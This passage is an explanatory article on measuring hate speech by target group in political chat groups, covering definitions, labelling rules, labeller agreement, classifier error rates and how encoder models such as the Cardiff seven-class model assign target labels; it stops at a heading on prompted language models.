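# Measuring hate speech in political chat by target group: classifiers, their errors and comparisons across elections

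## What the classifiers measure

Measuring hate speech in political chat is a branch of computational social science, the study of society through large digital records. Researchers collect messages from chat groups where people discuss an election, run them through a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories), and count how many attack women, Muslims, immigrants or some other group. Then they compare the counts between political camps or between stages of a campaign. There are too many messages to read by hand. Buzelin, Malaquias and colleagues (2025) collected more than 30 million for *Analyzing Political Discourse on Discord during the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election*.

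The result is the number of messages that the classifier labelled as hateful. It differs from the number that really were hateful by an amount that depends on the definition of hate and on the classifier's mistakes, which are more likely in chat.

### Political chat

Discord began in 2015 as a service for video-game players. Its users meet in communities called servers, which any user can set up, and each server has channels for separate subjects. A Telegram channel, by contrast, is a broadcast feed that subscribers mostly just read, while every member of a Telegram group can write, according to the primer in *Characterizing and Detecting Propaganda-Spreading Accounts on Telegram* (2024).

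WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so even the company cannot read them, but some groups are public. *Analyzing and characterizing political discussions in WhatsApp public groups* (2018), an early study of 81 such groups, describes how members post invitation links on open platforms, where anyone, including researchers, can follow them. *A Sticker is Worth a Thousand Words* (2024) draws on more than 6 million messages from 1,063 public groups during Brazil's 2022 campaign. To study private groups, researchers need the members' help. In *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp*, Liu, Rahimian and Garimella (2025) used chats from 5,953 groups, donated by 3,500 people in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh.

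Most chat messages are very short. In *Topic-wise Exploration of the Telegram Group-verse*, Perlo, Paoletti and colleagues (2024) followed 669 public Telegram groups, 58 of them political, for two months. In the English-language politics groups, about 80% of text messages had fewer than 30 characters ("Did you watch the debate?" has 25). Only about half of the 5.2 million WhatsApp messages in Liu and colleagues' collection were text, and a text classifier cannot detect hate in a picture.

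Messages this short depend on earlier messages for their meaning. "Typical" is harmless under a post about the weather but may be a jab at all women under a post about a female candidate. Researchers can recover the link between two Discord messages if the sender used the reply button, but not if the sender simply typed the next line. Context also changes human judgements. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) examined ratings of comments on news sites. When raters saw each reply alone, replies to toxic (roughly, rude or hostile) comments were 2.48 times as likely to be rated toxic as other replies. The ratio was 3.36 among raters who also saw the earlier comment.

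Chat communities largely moderate themselves. Discord leaves rule-setting to each server's administrators and moderators, and Telegram's moderators can delete messages and ban accounts as they see fit. Researchers who download an archive later can't see what moderators deleted, so a server may look peaceful either because its members are or because moderators removed the hostile messages.

Some chat messages come from bots, automated accounts that greet newcomers, run games or enforce rules. In *Discord Unveiled*, Aquino, Bento and colleagues (2025) gathered 2.05 billion messages from 3,167 public Discord servers and found that bots had sent 17% of them. On Telegram, Perlo and colleagues found a median of four bots per group, and politics groups had the smallest share of bot messages. They could count only official bots, because an ordinary account running on a script looks like a person.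 Researchers usually want to exclude bots from the data, since thousands of automatic welcome messages make a server look less hateful than its members are.

Some people post far more than others. In the Telegram politics groups, only about a quarter of members wrote anything during the two months, while across all the groups a few users sent thousands of messages each. The share of messages that are hateful therefore doesn't measure the share of people who are hateful, and in a small server one angry member who posts often can raise it.

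### Hate speech, offensive language and toxicity

Hate speech is abuse aimed at people because of a group characteristic such as race, sex or religion. Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026), in *xList-Hate*, find two conditions that recur across laws, platform rules and research: the text targets somebody for a protected characteristic, and it expresses hostility or contempt. An invented example, "Women are too emotional to hold office," meets both conditions although it contains no rude words.

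Beyond that core, definitions vary in scope. International human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech, as the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* acknowledges. The UN's working definition leaves out speech about states and public officials, so an election message such as "The senator is a liar" does not count. Discord's *Hateful Conduct Policy Explainer* lists weight, housing status, source of income and gender among its protected characteristics, so "Men are worthless" could break Discord's rules. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) compares four research datasets, one of which would not count that message as hate because it excludes attacks on people for being male, white or heterosexual.

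Offensive language is coarse or insulting wording that does not attack a group, such as "That was a crap debate and the host is a damn fool." In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) had people sort tweets into hate speech, merely offensive language and neither. Word lists cannot separate hate speech from offensive language because they flag every message containing a listed term. Davidson and colleagues' classifier, trained on these labels, tended to label racist and homophobic tweets as hate speech and sexist ones as offensive, which could distort comparisons between the amount of sexism and the amount of racism. The two categories are still hard to separate. In Paschalides and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol labelled 42% of merely offensive posts as hate.

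Toxicity is a broader category that covers rude, insulting or hostile language, whether or not it attacks a group. "Nobody asked you, go away" is toxic, though it contains no swear word and mentions no group. The hate speech and offensive examples above would normally count as toxic too. Most research on toxicity has relied on Perspective, a free scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make people leave a discussion". According to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service stays active only until December 31, 2026.

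*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study Perspective API. Some of them use its toxicity score to answer questions about hate speech without mentioning the difference. Conversely, Buzelin and colleagues write of "toxic" language when reporting the output of a hate speech classifier. It therefore helps to check what a classifier labels before relying on the term in a paper's title.

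### One label or several

Binary labelling allows two answers, hate or not hate. It yields a total and tells nothing about who the targets are.

A multi-class classifier gives each message exactly one label from a fixed list. The one that Buzelin and colleagues used has seven: sexism, racism, disability, sexual orientation, religion, other and not hate. They preferred it to Perspective because its categories are finer. A message like "Catholic women have no business in politics" attacks people for both sex and religion, but the classifier can give it only one of those labels, so the count for the other omits it.

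A multi-label classifier can assign two target groups to the same message. The totals by target may then add up to more than the number of hateful messages, so their sum is not a reliable overall count.

Perspective returns six scores between 0 and 1 for every text: toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat. Researchers turn a score into a label by choosing a threshold, and a lower threshold flags more messages. Hartmann and colleagues stress that the scores can't naturally be read as frequencies. A score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of such messages are toxic.

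### Counting the errors

Suppose that people read 1,000 messages from a political server and judge 40 of them hateful. A binary classifier then labels the same messages. A confusion matrix sets the two sets of labels against each other. The numbers here are invented:

| | Classifier: hate | Classifier: not hate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: hateful | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| People: harmless | 30 | 930 | 960 |
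| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Several measures follow from it.

- Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are hateful: 30 / 60 = 50%.
- Recall is the share of hateful messages that the classifier flags: 30 / 40 = 75%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags: 30 / 960 = 3.1%.
- F1 combines precision and recall through their harmonic mean, which stays near the lower of the two: 2 × 0.50 × 0.75 / (0.50 + 0.75) = 0.60.
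- Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all classes. For the harmless class, precision is 930 / 940 and recall 930 / 960, which gives an F1 of 0.98. Macro-F1 is then (0.60 + 0.98) / 2 = 0.79.

The list omits accuracy, the share of all messages that the classifier labels correctly, because it can be high even when a classifier finds no hate speech. The classifier in the table has an accuracy of 96%, but a program that never flagged anything would score the same, because 960 of the 1,000 messages are harmless. That program's macro-F1 would be only 0.49, because macro-F1 gives the small hateful class the same weight as the large harmless one. With seven labels, each counts for a seventh. Macro-F1 can still make a classifier look better than it is. The one in the table scores 0.79, even though half of its flags are wrong.

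Some classifiers miss less hate speech than others but wrongly flag more posts. On a set of posts from Twitter and the lightly moderated network Gab, Paschalides and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna caught 94% of the hateful posts, but only 49% of its flags were correct. GPT-6 Sol caught 78%, and 64% of its flags were correct. About 31% of the posts were hateful. Where hateful posts are rarer, a classifier with the same recall and false-positive rate has lower precision.

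### Flagged share and prevalence

The flagged share is the percentage of messages that the classifier labels as hateful, which is 6% in the table. Prevalence is the percentage that are actually hateful under the study's definition, which is 4%. The classifier overstates the total because its 30 false alarms outnumber its 10 misses. If there had been only 10 false alarms, the flagged share would have equaled prevalence, even though 20 messages would still have been misclassified. The classifier would then have been accurate enough for estimating the total, but not for a moderator deciding whom to ban.

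Questions about elections concern the prevalence of hate speech, such as whether members of one camp wrote more of it than members of the other, or whether hate against women grew once a woman was the candidate. But for millions of messages that nobody has read, researchers observe only the share that the classifier flags.

If the classifier made errors at the same rates everywhere, a comparison would at least show correctly which server had more hate speech, but there is no reason to expect equal rates. A second server might have the same 40 hateful messages per 1,000, of which the classifier again catches 30. But its members swear and bicker more, and the classifier wrongly flags 60 of their harmless messages. It therefore flags 9% of messages on the second server, against 6% on the first. The second server appears to have 50% more hate speech, but the entire difference comes from false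 alarms.

Yue and Vance compared a model's toxicity labels with human ratings on 1.25 million news comments. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled 22% of the comments toxic, while at least half of the human raters did so for only 7.6%. Among comments that the raters considered non-toxic, the model flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those that used it four or more times. Replies deep in a thread address other people more often, so toxicity rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply by the model's labels, but fell slightly, by 0.12 points, by the human labels. The comments came from news sites and the raters were judging toxicity, so the size of the effect may not carry over to hate speech in chat. The same bias could still make a camp whose members argue with each other directly look worse than one whose members post slogans.

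### The steps of a study

A study that aims at prevalence goes through six steps.

1. Define the targets. Researchers choose the target groups, meaning the groups of people whom hateful messages attack and not merely mention, and write rules for what counts as an attack.
2. Label. People apply those rules to a sample of messages by hand, preferably with the preceding messages in view.
3. Classify. The classifier labels the whole collection, after researchers have removed the bots they can identify.
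4. Check. Researchers compare the classifier's labels with human labels on a validation sample, messages from the very chat under study, and do so separately for each camp and period.
5. Correct. They use the measured errors to turn each flagged share into an estimate of prevalence with a margin of uncertainty.
6. Compare. They set the corrected estimates for different camps and periods side by side, and ask whether the differences are larger than the uncertainty.

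## Choosing target groups and writing the labelling rules

A study can only measure hatred of a group if that group is on its list. If immigrants are missing from the list, attacks on them are counted under race or "other", or not at all. Researchers who use a ready-made classifier also adopt its list. Buzelin and colleagues' Discord study merged 44 finer categories into seven classes, none of which covers parties or politicians. Researchers who label messages themselves can choose which groups to include, preferably before they see any results.

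### Which groups to list

The list of target groups has to fit the country. Leonardelli, Casula and colleagues (2025) labelled about 4,000 Telegram messages, half of them Italian and half Polish, for *MuLTa-Telegram*. They adapted a list made for the United States to get nine groups: women, LGBTQ+ people, people with disabilities, Jews, Muslims, Christians, people of colour, Romani people, and people of other origins, including migrants. Of the 411 hateful Italian messages, 99 attacked people of colour. Only 8 of the 249 hateful Polish messages did, while 73 attacked people of other origins, often Ukrainian refugees.

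Another 115 Italian and 55 Polish messages were labelled "other", more than a fifth of the hateful messages in each language. When "other" is that large in a trial round, reading through it may reveal a group that deserves its own label. Some listed groups hardly appeared. Only three Italian and four Polish messages attacked Muslims, far too few to compare two political camps, even though Leonardelli and colleagues had searched for relevant material. They picked about three quarters of the messages because each contained at least two keywords for the same group. Because of this selection, their percentages don't show how common hate is on Telegram.

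A short list of target groups can omit the group that an election study is about. *Hate Speech Targets Detection in Parler using BERT* (Schneider, Ghantous and colleagues, 2023) sorts 276 posts from Parler, a lightly moderated social network, into six classes: Jewish, Islam, Homosexual, African, Politician and Other. Attacks on women fall under Other, so a study that used this scheme for a campaign with a woman candidate could not count sexism.

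### Parties and politicians

Much of the abuse in political chat concerns politics, so the biggest decision is whether to count political abuse as hate. In *ParsHate*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) labelled 10,000 Persian tweets from 2013 to 2022 with seven target categories: gender, politics, religion, nationality, occupation, ethnicity and other. Politics, which covers ideologies, parties, politicians and their supporters, accounts for 76% of the hateful tweets, while gender accounts for 2%. Excluding politics would reduce the hateful share of the dataset from 31% to about 7%.

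In some countries, political and ethnic targets overlap too much to separate cleanly. For *Exploring Boundaries and Intensities in Offensive and Hate Speech*, Ayele, Jalew and colleagues (2024) had five people label each of about 8,300 tweets in Amharic, a major language of Ethiopia. The labellers put 53.4% of the hate targets under politics and 38.8% under ethnicity. (These counts must include tweets that only a minority of the five considered hateful, because more tweets have a target than have a majority for hate.) Ethnicity together with politics made up 83% of the main combinations of targets. Most Ethiopian parties have an ethnic base, so an insult to a party is often also an insult to an ethnic group. All five labellers called a tweet about "the terrorist Oromo-led government" hateful, but they disagreed on whether its target was ethnic, political or both.

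Definitions used for political text differ widely on this point:

- Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, studied posts about the 2024 US election and counted personal attacks on political figures as hate speech. The instructions to their labellers even included false statements that damage a person's reputation.
- The coders for *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026) counted attempts to degrade, harass or intimidate people over political differences.
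- Singhal and Joshi (2026), in *When Words Wear Masks*, left out personal attacks on specific public figures and kept only hate directed at collective identities.
- Jafri, Rauniyar and colleagues (2024), in *CHUNAV*, sorted the targets of hateful Hindi tweets from Indian state elections into individuals, organizations and communities, so a party can be a target of hate. Leonardelli and colleagues ruled the opposite: hostility to an organization is not hate unless it extends to the members.

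Labellers can apply a narrow definition of hate speech too broadly. Schneider and colleagues drew their 276 posts at random from Parler posts that earlier labellers had given the highest hate score. Those labellers were supposed to count only hate against minorities, but most of the posts turned out to belong under Politician or Other.

Political abuse can instead have its own label, outside the hate total. *The Enemy from Within* (2025) does this for Israeli politics. Its labellers marked "delegitimization", roughly language that denies a political opponent's legitimacy, in 1,812 of 10,410 Hebrew sentences. A separate label is the safest choice for comparing camps, because readers can check whether the result changes when they add political abuse to the hate total. If labellers combine the two, separating them later requires rereading the messages.

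### Majority groups

If the labelling rule protects only minorities, labellers will count "Muslims are brainless sheep" as hate speech but not "White evangelicals are brainless sheep", even though the insult is the same. The rule can be defended, since hate against a vulnerable group may do more damage, but it can bias a comparison between parties. If one camp's members mostly insult minorities and the other's mostly insult white Christians, the rule mainly lowers the second camp's total.

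If a single gender category covers attacks on both women and men, a rise in gender hate after a woman enters the race could come from attacks on men. Recording which of the two each message attacks avoids this problem. Bokaei and colleagues did this when they labelled tweets.

### A group that a message only mentions

A message can name a group without attacking it, so Leonardelli and colleagues recorded both every listed group that a message mentioned, hateful or not, and the one group that a hateful message attacked. A mention counted even if the group was not the main subject, but labellers were not to infer an attack on Muslims from talk about Islam or a Muslim country, or to treat reporting someone else's hateful words as hate speech. One Italian message mocked a "typical hypocritical Christian" who goes to church but would like to exterminate believers in Islam. It mentions Muslims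 and Christians, and the labellers judged it not hateful, although another team might have seen an attack on Christians.

Recording mentions also lets researchers measure hostility in a second way, as the share of mentions that are attacks. Suppose 1,000 of a server's 100,000 messages in June mention women, and 50 of those attack them. By August a woman is the candidate, and 4,000 of 100,000 messages mention women, of which 200 are attacks. The share of all messages that attack women has quadrupled, from 0.05% to 0.2%, but the share of mentions that are attacks is still 5%. A woman reading the chat sees four times as many attacks, although members are no more hostile than before when women come up.

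Researchers can record stance towards candidates, meaning whether a message supports or opposes them. Grimminger and Klinger (2021), in *Hate Towards the Political Opponent*, labelled 3,000 tweets from the 2020 US election as for, against, mixed or neutral towards Donald Trump and Joe Biden, or as not mentioning them. They used "neutral" for tweets that only stated facts or quoted somebody, or whose position was unclear. Separately, they labelled whether each tweet was hateful or offensive. Of the tweets against Biden, 26.7% were hateful or offensive, compared with 18.5% of those against Trump. However, there were more hateful or offensive tweets against Trump (156) than against Biden (108), because more than twice as many tweets opposed Trump.

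These percentages are weak evidence that Biden's opponents were more hateful. Grimminger and Klinger counted name-calling such as "Dementia Joe" and "DonTheCon" as hateful or offensive, although neither attacks a group. Their search terms for finding tweets also included "Sleepy Joe", "Phony Kamala" and other insulting nicknames for the Democrats but none for Trump, as they acknowledge in part. And a tweet's stance doesn't show whom it insults, since a tweet can oppose Biden and insult a journalist.

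### The same message under three schemes

Take an invented message about a woman candidate: "Muslims can't be trusted, women can't lead and Democrats are crooks. She's all three."

Under a single-label scheme such as that of Leonardelli and colleagues, the labeller chooses the identity that is "most harmed", which here could be her sex or her religion. Under a multi-label scheme with a politics category, such as that of Bokaei and colleagues, the message gets three labels: women, Muslims and Democrats. Under a multi-label scheme that covers only protected groups, it gets only the labels for women and Muslims, and the attack on Democrats goes unrecorded.

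Now suppose that a server group posts 2,000 messages. Twenty are like the example, 10 attack only women, 10 attack only Muslims and 60 attack only Democrats. Under the single-label scheme, the labellers choose women for all 20 of the mixed messages. The bars of the final chart would then have these heights:

| | Single label | Several labels | Several labels, protected groups only |
|---|---|---|---|
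| Women | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Muslims | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Democrats | 60 | 80 | no bar |
| Sum of the bars | 100 | 140 | 60 |
| Hateful messages | 100 (5%) | 100 (5%) | 40 (2%) |

The same number of messages attacked women as attacked Muslims, but the single-label chart makes it look as if women attract three times as much hate. The chart would have shown the reverse if the labellers had judged religion to be the more harmed identity.

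The choice can also reverse a comparison between camps. Suppose that a second server group also posts 2,000 messages, of which 60 attack women and none attack a party. The second server group is less hateful than the first if attacks on parties count (3% against 5%), but more hateful if only attacks on protected groups count (3% against 2%).

### Measuring agreement

People who follow the same rules still disagree about particular messages. Simply counting how often they agree is misleading, because two people who label nearly everything harmless will agree most of the time by chance. Kappa corrects for this. Cohen's kappa is for two labellers, and Fleiss' kappa works for any fixed number of labels per message. Both have the form

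κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where P is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose three people label 10 messages. All three agree that 2 are hateful and 6 are harmless. They split two to one on the other 2, with the majority calling one hateful and the other harmless.

1. Three labellers form three pairs. On a unanimous message all three pairs agree, and on a split message only one does. Observed agreement is the average over the messages: P = (8 × 1 + 2 × 1/3) / 10 = 0.87.
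2. Of the 30 labels, 9 are "hateful" (30%) and 21 are "harmless" (70%). Two labels drawn at random in these proportions would match with probability Pₑ = 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58.
3. Fleiss' kappa is (0.87 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.68 before rounding P.

If all 8 unanimous messages had been harmless, P would still be 0.87. But only 10% of the labels would then be "hateful", so chance agreement would be 0.82 and kappa would drop to 0.26. The labellers would have agreed only on the easy messages. This is common in chat, where most messages are harmless.

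The table compares the five datasets with labelling rules for political or group targets. Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic, also has a maximum of 1, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Dataset | Targets per hateful message | Political targets | Mentions without hate | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardelli and colleagues | One | No category | Recorded for listed groups | Alpha 0.68 (Italian), 0.41 (Polish) |
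| Bokaei and colleagues | Several | Politics | Not recorded | Fleiss' kappa 0.69 for hate, 0.60 for target |
| Schneider and colleagues | One | Politician | Not recorded | Disputes settled by discussion |
| Ayele and colleagues | Several | Politics | Not recorded | Fleiss' kappa 0.49 |
| Grimminger and Klinger | Stance instead of target | Name-calling counts | Recorded for candidates | Cohen's kappa 0.73, then 0.62 with a new labeller |

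Labellers usually find it harder to agree on whom a message targets than on whether it is hateful. Ayele and colleagues' five labellers agreed completely on only 14.3% of the hate targets. Bokaei and colleagues' labellers agreed least on tweets that conveyed hate indirectly, through a cultural or historical reference that not everyone recognized (kappa 0.43). Labellers from outside a chat community will have similar trouble with its running jokes.

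Trial rounds can help labellers apply the rules much more consistently. In Grimminger and Klinger's first round of 100 tweets, two labellers had a kappa of −0.02 for hateful or offensive language, slightly worse than chance. After they discussed their disagreements, wrote more detailed rules and stressed that name-calling counts, kappa rose to 0.42. After another discussion, in which they added abusive abbreviations they had missed, it reached 0.73. A third person who had not taken part in the discussions then labelled tweets with a kappa of 0.62 against one of the original two, which suggests that the written rules worked without discussion. Leonardelli and colleagues' labellers had no chance to discuss and revise their labels, which may partly explain the low Polish figure.

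The name-calling rule helped the labellers agree, but it also moved their measure away from hate speech towards insults in general, so high agreement doesn't make the definition right.

### Who the labellers are

Labellers can disagree even when they are careful. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) cites studies in which supporters of different parties labelled identical images differently, and others in which labellers' backgrounds affected their judgements of hate speech. Research cited in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) found that amateurs label more text as hate speech than experts do, even after both have had training.

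There is little evidence on how labellers' politics affect their labelling of election posts. Wang and colleagues recruited 34 US crowd workers and asked about their politics. Workers further to the right used the hate label more often, but the correlation was weak (about 0.14). The sample was small and the definition of hate included attacks on politicians, so the result is weak evidence of how conservatives in general would label sexism or racism.

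*Hope vs. Hate* (2025) used a larger panel of 375 people to label responses to LGBTQ+ news for supportive "hope speech", and their labels differed by party. Separate models trained on the labels of Republicans, Democrats and independents agreed with one another more than the people had, but some of the political difference remained. A classifier can therefore pick up the politics of the people who labelled its training data.

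The same study found a kappa of 0.449 between LGBTQ+ labellers and the rest. That figure alone doesn't show a gap between the two groups, because LGBTQ+ people may disagree with one another just as much. *IYKYK* starts from the hypothesis that agreement about slurs is low even within the communities they target. Hiring one member of each target group therefore doesn't guarantee that the labels reflect that group's view.

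When a study compares political camps, labellers may judge the other side's messages more harshly. If they do, and most of them lean the same way, the opposing camp will look more hateful, yet agreement between labellers (kappa) may still be high. Researchers can hide which server a message came from, give every message to labellers from both sides, and record each labeller's politics. They can then calculate the result separately using each side's labels.

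### Majority vote or every vote

Most datasets keep one label per message, usually the majority's. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, examined the information this discards in HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts that three people each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. The labellers disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In 42.6% of the disputed test posts, all the labellers saw some harm and disagreed only on whether it was hate speech.

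They also checked whether the labellers had misread these posts. HateXplain's labellers had highlighted the words that justified their choice. In 73% of the pairs who chose different labels, the highlighted words overlapped substantially, and some pairs had marked exactly the same words. These labellers had apparently noticed the same thing but disagreed about which label it called for.

Perspectivism is the view that researchers should treat such disagreement as information. One way is to train a classifier on soft labels, which preserve the split, so two votes for hate and one for offensive become 0.67 and 0.33. So far the gains are modest. Muhumuza and colleagues' ordinary classifier correctly classified about 80% of undisputed posts and 58% of disputed ones, and soft labels made no real difference. A version that learned each labeller's habits separately and averaged the predictions did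 slightly worse on disputed posts, at 55%, though it was less confident when it was wrong. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, found that soft labels brought predictions closer to the labellers' judgements on contested comments but further from them on unanimous ones.

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the labelling has to change, for example by replacing the hate/offensive choice with a scale from 1 to 5, but they have not tested this. Bokaei and colleagues, by contrast, wrote detailed rules, treated agreement as a mark of quality, and settled disputes by majority vote and discussion. Their approach suits a study of how many messages break a stated rule, where a lone dissenting vote may well be a mistake.

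Keeping the individual votes takes no extra work, and the number of votes required to call a message hateful can change the total a lot. Suppose that three people label 1,000 messages. Twenty messages get three votes for hate, 30 get two and 60 get one. By majority vote, 5% of the messages are hateful. If a single vote is enough, the figure is 11%, and if all three must agree, it is 2%. A researcher who has kept the votes can repeat the comparison between camps at each threshold. If the more hateful camp changes with the threshold, the result depends on how broadly the labellers interpret hate.

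## How a classifier assigns a target label

Once people have labelled a few thousand messages, a program can learn to imitate their labels on millions more. Researchers usually take a text encoder, a neural network that turns text into numbers, and fine-tune it by training it further on the labelled examples. They can also ask a general-purpose language model for the label, have it fill in a checklist, or use a ready-made toxicity score.

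### From words to a label

A multi-class encoder labels a message in five steps.

1. It splits the message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common word like "women" is usually one token, while a rare slur or a misspelling breaks into several. It also adds a marker token at the start.
2. It replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in RoBERTa-base, a widely used encoder). At this stage the vector for "trash" does not depend on the words around it.
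3. It passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts every token's vector using the others. The results are context vectors. The one for "trash" now differs between "Women are trash" and "Take out the trash".
4. A small final layer takes the marker token's context vector, which by now combines information from the whole message, and computes one score for each class.
5. The softmax formula turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The class with the highest number becomes the label.

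The softmax value of class k is

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

where zₖ is the score of class k and the sum runs over all the classes. Take the message "Catholic women have no business in politics" and some invented scores:

| Class | Score z | exp(z) | Softmax value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.32 |
| Racism | −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.03 |
| Disability | −3.0 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Sexual orientation | −1.5 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
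| Religion | 1.6 | 4.95 | 0.21 |
| Other | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Not hate | 2.2 | 9.03 | 0.39 |
| Sum | | 23.25 | 1.00 |

"Not hate" has the highest probability of any class, at 0.39, although the six hate classes together have 0.61. This can happen when a message attacks two groups, because the probability is split between two hate classes. Researchers who want an overall total of hate messages can instead add up the probabilities of the hate classes and flag the message if the sum exceeds 0.5. That rule flags every message that the highest-class rule flags, and some more, so a paper should state which rule it used.

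A multi-label encoder follows the same first four steps, then gives each target its own yes/no output, 1 / (1 + exp(−zₖ)). These outputs need not add up to 1. If sexism scores 1.2 and religion 0.6, the outputs are 0.77 and 0.65. With a threshold of 0.5 the message gets both labels, and with a threshold of 0.7 it gets only sexism. Each target can have its own threshold, and a badly chosen one makes that target look more or less common than it is. Researchers should set the thresholds on hand-labelled messages before counting labels.

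The numbers inside the layers come from training. RoBERTa first learned to fill in hidden words in a large body of unlabelled text. During fine-tuning, a program runs labelled messages through the network and adjusts those numbers to reduce a penalty, −ln p, where p is the softmax value of the label that people chose. If they had chosen sexism for the message above, the penalty would be −ln 0.32 = 1.14. If the softmax value for sexism were 0.95, the penalty would be 0.05.

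Training can reinforce any pattern that lowers the penalty. If most of the attacks on a group come from a single dataset, the encoder may learn to recognize that dataset's topic or search terms instead of the hostility.

### The Cardiff model

The labels a classifier assigns depend heavily on its training data, as the seven-class model that Buzelin and colleagues used on Discord shows. In *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023) combined 13 existing datasets, kept only English-language tweets and removed near-duplicates. This left 83,230 tweets and no chat messages. A third of the tweets were hateful, whereas Antypas and Camacho-Collados cite a common assumption of about 1% across social media.

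Some of the datasets' 44 categories of hate were tiny ("economic" contained only four tweets), so Antypas and Camacho-Collados merged them into broader ones. They put attacks on immigrants under racism, attacks on men and on women under sexism, and attacks on any religion in a single class.

The table gives the number of tweets in each class, the share from that class's largest source, and the F1 scores (out of 100) of TimeLMs, a version of RoBERTa with extra training on tweets. The last column gives the F1 scores of the same encoder when fine-tuned on only one of the datasets, HateXplain.

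| Class | Tweets | From largest source | F1, all datasets | F1, HateXplain only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism | 7,938 | 36% | 72.2 | 52.1 |
| Racism | 8,216 | 45% | 72.9 | 16.5 |
| Disability | 1,438 | 96% | 74.2 | 0 |
| Sexual orientation | 1,170 | 44% | 76.9 | 58.8 |
| Religion | 709 | 35% | 52.6 | 31.8 |
| Other | 2,186 | 93% | 58.8 | 5.8 |
| Not hate | 55,651 | 23% | 90.6 | 86.0 |

The seven scores average 71.2 when the encoder is trained on all the datasets (the paper reports 71.6) and 35.9 when it is trained on HateXplain alone. HateXplain's training portion had only 21 disability tweets, and the encoder trained on it identified none in the test.

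Some of this collapse comes from having less data. Antypas and Camacho-Collados controlled for size in a separate test with only two classes, hate and not hate. TimeLMs trained on about 1,150 tweets drawn from all the datasets had an average macro-F1 of 64.0, against 61.0 for the best single dataset of that size. For another encoder, BERTweet, the gap was 10 points. The mixed samples also had equal numbers of hateful and harmless tweets, so variety may not explain the whole gap.

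The training data for some classes are much narrower than the class names suggest. One dataset supplied 1,387 of the 1,438 disability tweets and 2,033 of the 2,186 "other" tweets, and it contained no harmless tweets. An encoder could do well on both classes by recognizing the style of that dataset. Readers could not detect this from the F1 of 74.2 for disability, because the test tweets come from the same datasets as the training tweets.

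The racism class includes 3,727 tweets from a dataset about prejudice against East Asians during the COVID-19 pandemic and 2,474 from a dataset about hatred of women and immigrants. Together they make up three quarters of the class, which leaves about 2,000 tweets for all other racism, including racism against Black people. The East Asian dataset supplied only 105 harmless tweets, so the encoder had few examples of ordinary talk about China and the virus, a common subject in American political chat.

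The religion tweets come from three datasets in roughly equal numbers, but there are only 709 of them, and the classifier has its lowest F1 score on this target.

The only election dataset in the collection, Grimminger and Klinger's, has no target labels. Its 351 hateful or offensive tweets therefore belong to none of the hate classes, while its other 2,647 tweets count as "not hate". The seven-class model could learn from this dataset to recognize harmless election talk, but not abuse of a candidate's supporters. Across all 13 datasets, about 5,900 of the 27,579 hateful tweets have no target class.

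Cardiff NLP, the university's language-processing group, built the downloadable model on a newer encoder than the model in the table. Its F1 scores may differ, so users should look for scores measured on that version. They should also be careful with the sample code on its information page, because it loads a model that the paper lists as the two-class version. The example output on the page, however, shows target labels, such as sexism for "Women are trash 2."

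A related model, Cardiff NLP's *twitter-roberta-base-hate-latest-st*, has a separate class for hate based on origin, so it may suit a study of immigration better. It also has a class for age, but no "other" class.

### Transfer between target groups

A classifier trained to recognize hatred of one group often misses hatred of another. Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, tested this for ten groups, including women, Muslims and Arabs, Black people, Jews and white people. For each group they drew hateful texts in equal numbers from the same four datasets, so that differences between datasets would not distort the comparison. They trained an encoder on the texts targeting each group and tested it on those targeting the others. F1 for the hate class was often above 70 when the encoder was trained and tested on the same target, and often below 40 when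 the targets differed.

Encoders trained on hate speech against one religious group did comparatively well on other religious groups, and the same was true within race and within gender and sexuality. Transfer was worst from race or religion to gender and sexuality. It was better between race and religion, perhaps because people who express hatred often treat Muslims and Arabs as one group and attack Jews in both religious and racial terms. Whether a group was socially dominant or marginalized made less difference than which of these categories it belonged to.

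Some of the drop may come from the amount of training data, which was about 28,000 texts for women but only about 1,800 for men. Even so, a racism class trained mainly on attacks on East Asians and immigrants can't be assumed to work equally well for every ethnic group. Yoder and colleagues found too few texts attacking political groups to include them, so their experiment doesn't show how well a classifier trained on sexism or racism would detect hatred of party supporters.

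A classifier can perform much worse on a new dataset even when the target is the same. Antypas and Camacho-Collados trained BERTweet on one dataset about sexism, and it scored 87 on test tweets from that dataset but 52 on another dataset that was also mostly about sexism.

### Prompted language models

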